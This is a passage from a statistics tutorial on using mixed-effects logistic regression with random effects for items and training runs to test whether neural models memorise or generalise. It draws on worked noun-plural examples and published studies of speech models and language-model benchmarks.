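√(1/1,900 + 1/100 + 1/1,400 + 1/600) = 0.114

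Most of the standard error comes from the 100 wrong answers on seen nouns, the smallest count. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, from 1.87 to 2.32, or odds ratios from about 6.5 to 10.2. *Mirror symmetry and aging* treats an odds ratio of 1.68 as a small effect, 3.47 as medium and 6.71 as large.

This standard error is valid only if all 4,000 answers are independent, and they are not. If one run gets *ox* wrong without training on it, other runs probably will too. A run with a good seed may do slightly better on all 200 nouns. For an extreme example of dependence, suppose the researcher tests every run twice, each time taking its most probable answer. The second test gives the same 4,000 answers again. The formula counts all 8,000 answers as independent, so the standard error falls from 0.114 to 0.080 even though the second test added no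 information.

### Adding deviations for nouns and runs

A mixed-effects model contains both fixed and random effects, and it allows for the answers that share a noun or a run. For item *i* in run *j*, the equation is

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁ × seenᵢⱼ + uᵢ + vⱼ

- seenᵢⱼ is 1 if run *j* trained on item *i* and 0 if it did not.
- β₀, the intercept, is the log-odds for a held-out item of average difficulty in an average run.
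- β₁ is the exposure effect, the amount that training on an item adds to the log-odds. It is a fixed effect.
- uᵢ is the item's deviation, which is positive for an easy noun and negative for a hard one.
- vⱼ is the run's deviation, which is positive for a run that does well in general.

The deviations uᵢ and vⱼ are random effects, which means the model treats them as draws from normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviations σᵤ and σᵥ. The software estimates σᵤ and σᵥ along with β₀ and β₁.

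The usual R package for these models is lme4, and the command is:

```
glmer(correct ~ seen + (1 | item) + (1 | run),
      family = binomial, data = answers)
```

In this notation, `(1 | item)` gives every item its own deviation and `(1 | run)` does the same for runs. These effects are crossed because every run answers every item. *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items* (Baayen, Davidson and Bates, 2008) describes the same arrangement for experiments on people, where each person takes the place of a run.

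Suppose β₀ is 1.2, β₁ is 2.5, and the run's deviation is 0.2. If *ox* has a deviation of −3.0, its log-odds are −1.6 when held out and 0.9 when seen, so training on it raises the chance of *oxen* from 17% to 71%. If *lamp* has a deviation of 1.5, training on it raises the chance of *lamps* from 95% to over 99%. The exposure effect is 2.5 log-odds for both nouns, although *ox* gains 54 percentage points and *lamp* only about 5.

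Treating the nouns as draws from a distribution also allows a conclusion about other nouns of the same kind. Psycholinguists use the term "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" for drawing conclusions about a whole language from a few words, as if no other words could have been tested. *Examples of mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects and with binomial data* (2008) compared crossed mixed models with traditional ANOVAs on simulated and real data, and the mixed models were less likely to produce false positives.

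This basic model assumes that exposure adds the same amount to the log-odds of a correct answer for every noun in every run. In *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, Barr, Levy and colleagues recommend including every random effect that the design justifies. Here, that would mean also letting the exposure effect vary across nouns and runs.

The mixed model will usually give an exposure effect larger than 2.10. Suppose that, without training, the runs have a 95% chance of answering correctly on half the nouns and a 45% chance on the other half, for an average of 70%. To raise the average to 95%, exposure has to add 2.45 to the log-odds of every noun, which is an odds ratio of 11.6. The simple regression still gives 8.1, because it compares the odds of two averages, whereas β₁ compares the odds for the same noun in the same run. Both figures are correct, but researchers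 should not compare an odds ratio from one kind of regression with one from the other.

### How the software fits the model

The software looks for the values of β₀, β₁, σᵤ and σᵥ that make the observed answers most probable. The deviations are unobserved, so the software averages this probability over all the values they might have.

Suppose, for example, that a noun has a 50% chance of a correct answer in every run. The probability of three correct answers in three runs is 0.5³, or about 0.13. Now suppose the noun is equally likely to be easy, with a deviation of +2, or hard, with a deviation of −2. Its chance of a correct answer is then either 88% or 12%, and the probability of three correct answers is the average of 0.88³ and 0.12³, or about 0.34. If the answers for many nouns are all correct or all wrong, a large spread between nouns therefore makes the data more probable, and the software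 will estimate a large σᵤ.

In the real model, there are 220 deviations, one for each noun and run, and each can take any value. The average becomes an integral:

L(β₀, β₁, σᵤ, σᵥ) = ∫ P(answers | b) × f(b) db

Here L is the likelihood, b is the list of 220 deviations, P(answers | b) is the probability of the observed answers given those deviations, and f(b) is the probability density of the deviations. No formula gives this integral exactly, and because every run includes an answer for every noun, it can't be split into 220 easier integrals, one for each deviation.

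lme4 therefore uses the Laplace approximation. For each trial set of β₀, β₁, σᵤ and σᵥ, it finds the list of deviations at which P(answers | b) × f(b) is highest. It then replaces the surface around that peak with a bell-shaped one of the same height and curvature, whose volume has a known formula. Apart from differences in notation, *Approximate Inference for Multinomial Logit Models with Random Effects* gives the result as

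log L ≈ log P(answers | b̃) − ½ b̃ᵀΣ⁻¹b̃ − ½ log det Σ − ½ log det(H + Σ⁻¹)

where b̃ is the list of deviations at the peak, Σ is the matrix of their variances (σᵤ² for nouns and σᵥ² for runs), and H measures how sharply the fit to the answers worsens when the deviations move away from b̃. The first term is higher when the deviations fit the answers well, and the second lowers the total when they are large compared with their estimated spread. The last two account for the width of the peak.

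The approximation is less accurate when the peak isn't bell-shaped. If all 20 runs get *lamp* right, for example, the answers show that *lamp* is easy but put almost no upper limit on how easy. The search for the best values can also fail. For one model of the Hebrew data that let every effect vary between children, the replication got an interaction of 0.46 where Jaeger had reported 0.59, and lme4 warned that the search had not converged. The replication suggests that the data or the approximation may have changed slightly. After such a warning, a researcher should try a different search method or a simpler model before relying on the result.

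### Wald, likelihood-ratio and bootstrap tests

The quickest check of the exposure effect is the Wald test, which lme4 prints automatically. The test divides the estimate by its standard error and compares the result, z, with a standard normal distribution. In the simple regression, z is 2.10/0.114, or about 18.5, which is above the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level.

For a likelihood-ratio test, the researcher fits the model twice, once with exposure and once without it, and doubles the difference between the two log-likelihoods. If exposure has no effect, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level.

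In large samples with moderate effects, the square of z is close to the likelihood-ratio statistic. They can differ enormously when accuracy on seen items is close to 100%. The table shows the simple regression for the invented data, and again with 1,999 correct answers on seen nouns instead of 1,900:

| Correct on seen nouns | Exposure effect | Standard error | z² | Likelihood-ratio statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
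| 1,900 of 2,000 | 2.10 | 0.11 | 341 | 472 |
| 1,999 of 2,000 | 6.75 | 1.00 | 45 | 924 |

The second row has much stronger evidence for an exposure effect than the first, yet its z² is less than a seventh as large. With only one wrong answer, the data barely limit how large the effect might be, so the standard error grows faster than the estimate. With no wrong answers, the estimate is infinite and the Wald test is useless, but the likelihood-ratio test still works. This can easily happen, since the networks that Corkery and colleagues trained got 99.86% of their regular training verbs right.

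The likelihood-ratio test relies on a chi-squared approximation that is only good with enough nouns and runs. With four or five runs, the p-value can be far too small. Software for ordinary mixed models, where the outcome is a measurement rather than a yes or no, often corrects for this with Satterthwaite's method of calculating degrees of freedom. But Rune Haubo pointed out in the R mailing list thread *means, CIs from lmer, glmer* (2018) that the method is only meaningful for those models, not for logistic ones.

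A parametric bootstrap replaces the chi-squared distribution with a simulation:

1. Fit the model without exposure to the real answers.
2. Use it to simulate a new table of 4,000 answers, with newly drawn deviations for every noun and run.
3. Fit the models with and without exposure to the simulated table, and calculate the likelihood-ratio statistic.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 999.

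The p-value is the share of statistics at least as large as the real one, with the real one included in the count. With 999 simulations, it can't be lower than 1/1,000. The simulated tables have the same number of runs as the real one, and the software fits them with the same approximation, so the bootstrap largely corrects for both problems. It takes about 2,000 model fits and still assumes that the model is right, including that the deviations are normally distributed.

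Bootstrapping can also show that an interval is too wide. In *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects*, Humphrey and Swingley (2018) found that the usual intervals from a logistic model with random effects were conservative for data with many proportions at or near 0 and 1. They developed a bootstrap for such data and published it as an R package, glmmboot.

For most experiments like the invented example, the likelihood-ratio test is a sensible default. The bootstrap is worth the computing time if there are few runs or the p-value is near the threshold.

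### When the difference is not significant

A non-significant exposure effect doesn't show that a model generalises. In a small invented study, the models give 150 correct answers out of 200 for seen nouns (75%) and 140 out of 200 for held-out nouns (70%). The p-value is 0.26 if we treat the answers as independent. This result is compatible with no memorised predictions, but also with quite a lot of them, because the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.83 to 2.00, and an odds ratio of 2.00 would raise an accuracy of 70% to 82%.

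To show that exposure makes little difference, the researcher has to decide in advance which effects are too small to matter. Suppose the limits are odds ratios of 0.8 and 1.25, which would change an accuracy of 70% to 65% and 74% respectively. An equivalence test uses two one-sided tests to check whether the odds ratio is above 0.8 and whether it is below 1.25. If both are significant at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that any effect is within these limits. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the odds ratio lies entirely between them.

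| Invented study | Seen | Held out | 90% interval for the odds ratio | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 150 of 200 | 140 of 200 | 0.89 to 1.86 | not shown |
| Large | 1,410 of 2,000 | 1,400 of 2,000 | 0.91 to 1.15 | yes |

A researcher who chooses the equivalence limits after looking at the data can make almost any result count as equivalent.

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the effect lies within the limits. It combines the data with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each effect size was before the experiment, to produce a posterior distribution. If the prior treats all effect sizes as equally plausible, the probability that the odds ratio is between 0.8 and 1.25 is about 43% for the small study and 99.8% for the large one. The researcher can also report a 95% credible interval, which contains the odds ratio with 95% probability given the model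 and the prior. A prior that favours small effects would raise the 43%, so it is good practice to repeat the analysis with other priors.

Both methods work the same way with the mixed model, which accounts for differences between nouns and between runs. As with *genus*, a small exposure effect is evidence of generalisation only if the models also do well on held-out items.

### Regularity, frequency and architecture

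Researchers often want to know whether exposure matters more for some items or models than for others. They can find out by adding an interaction term, which is the product of two factors. For regularity, the equation becomes

log-odds = β₀ + β₁ × seen + β₂ × regular + β₃ × (seen × regular) + uᵢ + vⱼ

where "regular" is 1 for a noun with a regular plural and 0 otherwise. In R, `seen * regular` adds both factors and their product:

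```
glmer(correct ~ seen * regular + (1 | item) + (1 | run),
      family = binomial, data = answers)
```

Suppose that 150 of the 200 invented nouns are regular, that each noun is in the training data of exactly 10 runs, and that the 1,900 and 1,400 correct answers divide as follows:

| | Seen | Held out | Exposure effect (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 1,470 of 1,500 (98%) | 1,350 of 1,500 (90%) | 1.69 |
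| Irregular | 430 of 500 (86%) | 50 of 500 (10%) | 4.01 |

Without the random effects, β₁ is 4.01 and β₃ is 1.69 − 4.01, or −2.32. Exposure multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 55 for irregular nouns and by about 5 for regular ones. The interaction has a standard error of 0.28, again calculated as if the answers were independent.

The same coefficient measures how much more regularity matters for held-out nouns than for seen ones. Regularity adds 4.39 to the log-odds of a correct answer for a held-out noun and 2.08 for a seen noun, and the difference is again 2.32. In such a model, β₁ is the effect of exposure when "regular" is 0, so here it applies only to irregular nouns. Researchers sometimes misread it as the average exposure effect.

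For word frequency, the researcher can replace "regular" with the logarithm of how often each noun occurs in a large collection of English text. Subtracting the average from these values makes β₁ the exposure effect for a noun of average log frequency. A negative interaction means that training on a noun helps less when the noun is common. Using the full range of frequencies is better than dividing the nouns into "common" and "rare", which discards information. If a measure like this has to be split, the blog post *A psychology researcher asks* (2011) recommends making three groups and comparing the highest with the lowest.

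To test whether one architecture (the basic design of a network) depends more on exposure than another, the researcher trains several runs of each and adds the interaction between exposure and architecture to the regression. The number of runs then matters more than the number of answers, because with only one run of each architecture, no number of test items could separate the effect of the architecture from that of the seed.

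A significant exposure effect in only one of two architectures does not show that the effect differs between them. If the effect is 0.5 for one architecture and 0.3 for the other, each with a standard error of 0.2, only the first is significant. But the difference between them is 0.2 with a standard error of 0.28, which could easily be chance. An interaction measured in log-odds may also differ from the interaction in percentage points.

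### Speech models and unfamiliar words

*Visually Grounded Speech Models have a Mutual Exclusivity Bias* (Nortje, Oneață and colleagues, 2024) uses several of these regressions. It tests whether a neural network that learns to match recordings of single words with photographs shows mutual exclusivity, a preference that psychologists have observed in children. If a child who knows the word *elephant* sees an elephant and a guitar and hears the unfamiliar word *guitar*, the child usually picks the guitar, the object they have no name for.

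They trained the network on 13 familiar words, such as *clock*, *elephant* and *horse*, and kept 20 others, such as *guitar* and *bus*, for testing. In each of 1,000 test episodes, the network received one recording and two pictures, gave each picture a similarity score, and "chose" the one with the higher score. There were four versions of the network. The researchers meant the part that processes images to start either from random parameters or from parameters already trained on other images, and likewise for the part that processes sound. The accuracies, in percent, were:

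| Pretrained part | Familiar word, two familiar objects | Familiar word, one familiar and one new object | New word, one familiar and one new object | New word, two new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9 | 69.7 | 57.3 | 51.1 |
| Images | 85.9 | 86.9 | 59.3 | 48.7 |
| Sound | 75.8 | 70.9 | 55.9 | 50.5 |
| Both | 83.2 | 82.9 | 60.3 | 49.9 |

The fourth column is the test of mutual exclusivity, and chance is 50%. Nortje and colleagues fitted three kinds of mixed-effects logistic regression in lme4, each with the network's choice in each episode as the outcome:

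| Question | Fixed effects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does each version beat random choice? | version of the network, compared with a random chooser | all four did, significantly |
| Does pretraining strengthen the preference? | image pretraining, sound pretraining and their interaction | image pretraining strengthened it; sound pretraining alone weakened it |
| Do the networks do better with one new object than with two? | type of test, version and their interaction | yes, except in the version with only sound pretraining |

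All three regressions had random intercepts for trials, test episodes, individual recordings, object classes, pairs of classes and individual images. The paper reports which effects were significant but not the coefficients. The accuracies imply that the odds of choosing the new object were between 1.3 and 1.5 times those of the random chooser, so the preference was clear but weak.

The third regression checked for contamination. Objects from the test, such as chairs, could have appeared in the background of the training photographs. If the networks had learned their names that way, they should also have picked the right one of two new objects more often than chance. The version without pretraining scored 51.1%, significantly above chance, and the version with pretrained images scored significantly below it, but Nortje and colleagues consider both differences too small to be meaningful.

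These correct answers are generalised predictions, since the networks never trained on the new words, but they don't show that the networks linked the words to their meanings. When the recording was *ball* and the pictures showed an elephant and a guitar, the networks tended to choose the guitar, the new object. In such mismatched episodes, they chose the new object between 53% and 59% of the time, almost as often as when the word matched. The preference also varied greatly from word to word. When the word was *bus* and the pictures showed a bus and a boat, the best version chose the boat 91% of the time, perhaps because the two words start with the same sound.

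The study can't measure the effect of exposure on a given word, because each word was either familiar to all the networks or new to all of them. The drop from the second column to the fourth could be partly because the words or pictures in the fourth were harder.

Part of the second regression's result is wrong. Nortje (2024), in *Visually Grounded Speech Models for Low-Resource Languages and Cognitive Modelling*, the dissertation that includes this study, reports that a programming error had prevented the pretrained sound parameters from loading. The part that processes sound therefore started from essentially random parameters in all four versions, yet the regression had found a significant effect of pretraining it. Most likely, chance differences between training runs looked like an effect of pretraining, which can happen when a regression has many test episodes but few runs. As Nortje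 notes, the error doesn't affect the main finding that the networks preferred new objects for new words.

A second experiment supports that finding. In *The mutual exclusivity bias of bilingual visually grounded speech models*, Oneată, Nortje and colleagues (2025) used an improved network and trained each version with five seeds. The networks chose the new object 66.2% of the time in English, 67.6% in French and 67.3% in Dutch. The standard errors across seeds were 1.1 to 1.4 points, so chance differences between seeds can't explain the preference.

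The evidence that bilingual networks have a weaker preference, as many bilingual children do, is less convincing. Adding Dutch to the English training data lowered the figure from 66.2% to 63.5%, but the standard error of that difference is about 1.9 points if the seeds are independent. Adding Dutch to French raised the figure from 67.6% to 69.4%. Oneată and colleagues ran 18 significance tests on networks of three sizes and report that nine showed a significantly stronger preference in bilingual networks. This contradicts their abstract and most of their accuracies, so they probably meant "weaker". Nortje had reported a stronger preference in multilingual networks in a dissertation study described there as preliminary.

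## Random effects for items and for models

The basic mixed model assumes that exposure has the same effect for every noun in every run. This is probably false, because some plurals may be harder to store than others and some runs may memorise more. If the effect does vary, its estimated standard error can be much too small. Random slopes remove the assumption by letting the effect differ across nouns and runs.

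### Intercepts and slopes

With slopes for both nouns and runs, the equation becomes

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + uᵢ + vⱼ + (β₁ + sᵢ + rⱼ) × seenᵢⱼ

where β₁ is now the average exposure effect. The model has four kinds of random effect:

| Term | What varies | Example of a positive value |
|---|---|---|
| Item intercept, uᵢ | how easy the noun is when held out | *lamp*, which most runs get right without training on it |
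| Run intercept, vⱼ | how well the run does on held-out nouns | a run with a lucky seed |
| Item slope, sᵢ | how much training on the noun helps | a noun that runs memorise easily |
| Run slope, rⱼ | how much the run gains from training on a noun | a run that memorises more than most |

With the invented values from the basic model, training on *ox* raises the chance of *oxen* from 17% to 71%. If *ox* also has an item slope of 1.5, the chance after training is 92%. If the run also has a slope of 0.6, it is 95%.

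In R, `seen` joins the 1 inside each bracket:

```
glmer(correct ~ seen + (1 + seen | item) + (1 + seen | run),
      family = binomial, data = answers)
```

This command also estimates a correlation between the intercepts and the slopes. For nouns, the correlation will be negative if training brings hard and easy nouns to about the same level, since the hard ones then gain more.

The item slopes estimate how strongly the runs memorised each noun. They are more reliable than separate calculations for each noun because the regression combines the noun's own data with data from the other nouns, which statisticians call partial pooling. Suppose 9 of 10 runs got a noun right after training on it, and 1 of 10 got it right without training on it. From these 20 answers alone, the exposure effect is 4.4 in log-odds, with a standard error of about 1.5. If the average effect across nouns is 2.5, with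 a standard deviation of 1.5, the regression gives the noun's own data and the average about equal weight, and its estimate for this noun is about 3.45. With 100 runs on each side and the same percentages, the estimate would be about 4.2.

Partial pooling also gives a usable estimate for a noun like *ox*, whose effect would be infinite if calculated separately, because all ten of the runs that trained on it got it right. To turn a slope into counterfactual memorisation, the researcher must convert the log-odds back into two probabilities.

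### Clark's argument about words

Psychologists long treated the people in their experiments, but not the words, as a random sample. Herbert Clark named this the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in a 1973 paper. Suppose that 24 people all recognise 12 verbs faster than 12 nouns. A test that allows only for variation between people will give a very small p-value, even if the difference is due to a few unusually long nouns. Another thousand people tested on the same words would show the same difference, but it might disappear with new words. For the same reason, training more runs and testing them on the same 200 nouns shows little about other nouns.

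As Barr and colleagues recount, Clark proposed a statistic called min-F′, which combines a test over people with a test over words. For a time, the *Journal of Memory and Language* expected authors to report it. But many researchers thought it too strict, and the convention became to run the two tests separately and require both to be significant.

Barr's group simulated experiments in which two sets of words did not differ on average. A test that allowed only for variation between people found a significant difference in 42% of the experiments with 12 words and 34% of those with 24, although the rate should have been 5%. A mixed model with random effects for both people and words reduced these rates to 7.0% and 5.8%.

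### Item intercepts do not repair a fixed split

In that simulation, the words in each group were random draws from the same population. Many evaluations of neural models instead compare items that are in the training data of every run with items that are in none, and the two lists may come from different populations. Adding an item intercept does not remove any resulting bias from the comparison.

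In the earlier example, exposure has no effect, but easy nouns (90% correct) make up 80% of the seen list and 20% of the held-out list, and the rest are hard (40% correct). The average log-odds are 1.56 higher on the seen list, and a mixed model with item intercepts would estimate this difference as the effect of exposure. With 100 nouns on each list and many runs, the 95% interval would be about 1.27 to 1.85. The model assumes that the nouns' deviations average zero for both seen and held-out nouns, so the estimate of β₁ includes any systematic difference in difficulty between the lists.

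An item intercept improves the standard error. Without it, the regression would count 20 answers about *ox* as 20 independent pieces of evidence about nouns in general. This correction is enough for a valid test if a computer drew the two lists at random, because the lists then differ only by chance and the wider interval allows for that. If the lists came from different sources, the estimate stays wrong, and adding more nouns from those sources only narrows the interval around the wrong value. Counterbalancing removes this problem by comparing each noun with itself.

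A fixed split also makes item slopes impossible to estimate. If every run trained on *lamp*, there are no data on how runs do with *lamp* when they haven't trained on it. Barr and colleagues explain that infinitely many values of such a slope would fit the data equally well. lme4 may still print a number, but it would reflect only whether the seen nouns vary more or less in difficulty than the held-out ones. Run slopes can still be estimated, since every run is tested on both seen and held-out nouns.

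### The standard error in the noun example

The simple regression gave an exposure effect of 2.10 with a standard error of 0.114, on the false assumption that all 4,000 answers were independent. Suppose that the exposure effect has a standard deviation of 0.6 between runs and 1.5 between nouns. A rough correction adds the variance from each source:

SE² ≈ 0.114² + 0.6²/20 + 1.5²/200 = 0.013 + 0.018 + 0.011 = 0.042

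The standard error is therefore about 0.21, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio widens from 6.5–10.2 to about 5.5–12.2. The conclusion that exposure helps still holds, but an interval based on a standard error of 0.114 would contain the true effect in only about 72% of such experiments, instead of 95%.

How the 4,000 answers divide between runs and nouns makes a large difference:

| Design | From answers | From runs | From nouns | Standard error |
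|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 runs, 800 nouns | 0.013 | 0.072 | 0.003 | 0.30 |
| 20 runs, 200 nouns | 0.013 | 0.018 | 0.011 | 0.21 |
| 80 runs, 50 nouns | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.25 |

With five runs, the standard error cannot fall below 0.27, however many nouns are tested. For these two standard deviations, testing 200 nouns on each of 20 runs is close to the best way to collect 4,000 answers. A researcher with limited computing power may still have to use fewer runs, because training a model can take far more computation than testing a noun.

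This calculation is approximate. It assumes a counterbalanced design, in which differences in difficulty between nouns cancel out. It also mixes two scales, because 0.114 comes from the simple regression and the slopes belong to the mixed model, whose exposure effect is usually larger than 2.10. Finally, it treats the two standard deviations as known, which is most misleading with few runs. If we measured the exposure effect perfectly in each of five runs and found a standard deviation of 0.6, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation would still be 0.36 to 1.72. With 20 runs, it would be 0.46 to 0.88.

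### How item intercepts can make a comparison sharper

Random slopes make the standard error larger, but item intercepts often make a comparison more precise. If several models answer the same questions, the difficulty of each question affects all of them, so the analysis can remove this source of noise.

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, shows this with six open language models and 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 14 subjects. The models' accuracies ranged only from 23.8% to 29.1%. A mixed model with a random intercept for each subject gave a standard error of 0.0157 for the difference between two models, close to the figure for models tested on separate questions. Adding an intercept for each question reduced the standard error to 0.0130, almost the same as the 0.0128 from a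 paired test, which compares two models question by question.

The subject intercepts hardly helped because every model answered questions from every subject, and questions within a subject still varied a lot in difficulty. The choice of method also affected how many pairs of models differed significantly. Of the 15 pairs, five did in ordinary paired tests, three after a correction for 15 comparisons, and two in the mixed model with the same correction. The third pair had a p-value of 0.0034 in the mixed model, just above the limit of 0.0033.

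Mandujano Reyes used an ordinary linear mixed model, which measures differences in accuracy. In a logistic model, adding item intercepts may not reduce the coefficient's standard error, because the coefficient grows. But the coefficient usually grows proportionally more than its standard error, so the test still becomes more sensitive.

Comparing models task by task can make much smaller differences detectable. In *OpenGameEval*, Turkel, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on 84 programming tasks in Roblox Studio, a program for building games. They calculated that, for the median pair of models, the smallest difference the test would detect 80% of the time was 9.2 percentage points with task-by-task comparison and 18.3 points without it.

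### How many random effects to include

Psycholinguists disagree about the advice from Barr and colleagues to fit the "maximal" model, which includes every random effect that the design allows. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) argue in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* that unnecessary random effects make real differences harder to detect.

Both groups simulated experiments, so they knew whether there was a real effect:

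| Simulation | Random effects in the analysis | False positives | Real effects detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barr and colleagues: effect varies between people and between items | intercepts only | 49.8% | 93.5% |
| | maximal | 5.6% | 61.0% |
| Matuschek and colleagues: effect is the same for everyone | intercepts only | 5.1% | 45.5% |
| | maximal | 3.0% | 36.4% |

Barr's simulated experiments had 24 people and 24 items. Each person saw each item in only one of two conditions, just as each run in the noun example either trained on a noun or didn't. The intercepts-only model gave a significant result in half of the experiments without a real effect. It detected 93.5% of real effects, but mostly because it often gives significant results whether or not an effect exists. After Barr's group adjusted the threshold so that both models had at most 5% false positives, the intercepts-only model detected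 53.1% of real effects and the maximal model 59.1%.

Matuschek and colleagues simulated reaction times from 50 people and 20 items. When the effect didn't vary between people or items, the maximal model missed real effects noticeably more often than a simpler model. Their preferred method starts with the maximal model and removes random effects one at a time until a removal makes the fit significantly worse. They set the significance level at 0.2 instead of 0.05 to avoid removing terms too readily. When the effect varied slightly, this method detected more real effects than the maximal model, and its false positive rate was not much higher than the maximal model's highest rate.

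The two sets of results are compatible. Barr's group drew the slope variances from the same range as the noise variance, so the effect usually varied a great deal. In the simulations by Matuschek's group, the standard deviation of the slopes was at most 120 milliseconds, against 300 for the noise. Barr's group also found that starting from the maximal model and removing terms worked reasonably well, but objected that this gained little and left researchers too much freedom to pick a convenient model. Matuschek's group complained that journals and reviewers had turned "keep it maximal" into a rule. In 2025, *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension* still described the maximal and data-driven approaches as the field's two main philosophies.

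The case for including item slopes in a test of memorisation is strong. Omitting them assumes that exposure helps all items equally, and researchers run such a test because they suspect that it does not. Run slopes should also stay in unless there is good evidence that runs of the same procedure memorise about equally. However, neither set of simulations used right-or-wrong answers. Barr and colleagues warn that logistic models are harder to fit, partly because each answer carries less information, and that removing terms from these models may be easier to justify.

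An interaction needs its own random effects. In the regression that tests whether exposure matters more for irregular nouns, each run is tested on both regular and irregular nouns, so the interaction between exposure and regularity can vary between runs, and the maximal model includes a run slope for it. The model can't include an item slope for the interaction, because a noun is either regular or irregular. Barr's group had said that such a slope "cannot be estimated, and is not needed", a rule that Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, later called technically correct but inadequate.

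Leaving out all item slopes because of this rule would be a serious mistake, because the exposure effect still varies among irregular nouns and among regular ones. In the invented example, the standard error of the interaction was 0.28, assuming independent answers. If the exposure effect varied with a standard deviation of 1.5 within each kind of noun, the standard error would be about 0.37, even before allowing for differences between runs.

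### Singular fits

lme4 often warns that a fit is singular. This means that its best estimate of some standard deviation is exactly zero, or that its best estimate of a correlation is exactly 1 or −1. It usually happens when a model has more random effects than the data can support.

A variance estimate of zero doesn't show that there is no variation. Suppose the exposure effect varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each run's own estimate of the effect comes from 100 seen and 100 held-out nouns, and chance alone gives these estimates a standard deviation of about 0.51. The real variation increases this only to 0.55. In roughly a third of experiments with 20 runs, the estimates would vary less than chance predicts, and the software would probably estimate the variation as zero. This would do little harm here, since including the variation would raise the standard error only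 from about 0.155 to 0.162. Missing a larger source of variation can matter much more. Mandujano Reyes simulated questions whose clusters affected the answers, and a mixed model still returned a singular fit with no clustering.

The first thing to remove is the correlation between intercepts and slopes. In Barr's simulations, models without these correlations performed almost as well as the maximal model, but only with a suitable coding of the conditions. Exposure should then be −0.5 for held-out nouns and 0.5 for seen ones:

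```
answers$seen_c <- answers$seen - 0.5
glmer(correct ~ seen_c + (1 | item) + (0 + seen_c | item) +
        (1 | run) + (0 + seen_c | run),
      family = binomial, data = answers)
```

With the usual coding of 0 for held-out nouns and 1 for seen nouns, a model without correlations between random intercepts and slopes cannot represent seen nouns as varying less in difficulty than held-out ones. Yet seen nouns will vary less if training brings most of them close to 100% accuracy. The coding above only requires the two groups to vary equally.

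If the fit is still singular, researchers differ about what to remove next. Barr and colleagues suggest removing intercepts before slopes, since a missing intercept mainly makes the test less sensitive, while a missing slope produces false positives. *Towards a distributed connectionist account of cognates and interlingual homographs* (2019) instead planned to remove the slope with the smallest variance and keep the intercepts, on the grounds that a model without them ignores the repeated measurements. Fixing the order in advance prevents researchers from choosing the model with the best p-value, though the study didn't need to use its plan.

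*Sensory sharpening and semantic prediction errors unify competing models of predictive processing* (2026) searched for the largest set of random effects that did not produce a singular fit. This set differed between the study's two experiments, so their standard errors accounted for different kinds of variation.

Removing all the slopes is the riskiest choice. *Asymmetrical cross–linguistic semantic activation in Portuguese–English–Chinese trilinguals* (2026) did this because models with slopes were singular with only 24 items for each direction of translation. Slopes that are hard to estimate from so few items can still be large. In Barr's simulations with 24 items, leaving them out produced false positives in half of the experiments.

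A Bayesian model is a good alternative. Its prior can make a standard deviation of exactly zero implausible, and the results then reflect the remaining uncertainty. Matuschek and colleagues note that maximal models usually converge in Bayesian software, but they leave open whether fitting such large models makes sense. A researcher can also put a plausible standard deviation for the missing slope into the hand calculation above. If the exposure effect remains significant, the singular fit doesn't affect the main conclusion.

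### What counts as a model

The random effects for runs describe variation in a larger population, which the researcher has to define. For the 20 noun runs, the population is all the models that the same training procedure could produce with other seeds and other random halves of the nouns.

A single run can be a poor guide to this population. The past-tense networks that Corkery and colleagues trained varied widely in how well they matched human choices on invented verbs, for both regular and irregular forms. For irregular forms, the correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.41. Kirov and Cotterell had earlier used one trained network and reported correlations near the top of the range that Corkery's group found.

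Corkery and colleagues then treated each run as one participant and combined the answers of 50 runs. For regular forms, the combined answers matched people better than a typical single run did, with a correlation of 0.45 against an average of 0.32. For irregular forms, the match was worse, at 0.19 against 0.31. The average behaviour of a group of runs can therefore differ from that of a typical run, and a report should make clear which one it describes.

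Models that differ only in their seed may represent too narrow a population. Boquet, Delisle and colleagues (2019), in *DECoVaC*, trained three kinds of image classifier 9,000 times, varying the seed and the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate. In their mixed model, accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points between hyperparameter settings and only 0.6 between seeds, with another 2.1 points unexplained. Runs that differ only in seed are therefore enough for a claim about one exact recipe, but a claim about an architecture should rest on runs with different settings. The figure for seeds is probably too low, because it measures only what all runs with the same seed number had in common. There is no particular reason for a seed number that raises accuracy in one architecture to raise it in another, so most of the variation caused by seeds would be counted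 as unexplained.

Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, summarise this kind of variation in a reliability coefficient:

reliability = variance between test items / total variance

The total includes variation between training settings and unexplained variation. A high value means that a score depends mostly on the item and little on the training settings. Under one convention they cite, values below 50% are poor and values above 90% are excellent. The coefficient also depends on the choice of items. Adding very easy and very hard nouns would raise it without making the runs more consistent, so the separate variances are worth reporting too.

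Released commercial models are harder to treat as random draws, since models from one developer often share training data and methods. Turkel and colleagues allowed for this by grouping their 13 models into four families (Claude, Gemini, GPT and GLM). They estimated each model's overall ability and found that 79% of the variance in ability was between families (95% interval 71% to 87%). An analysis without the grouping still gave 76%, so the grouping in the statistical model didn't create this result. When they assigned the models to families at random, the figure fell to 25%.

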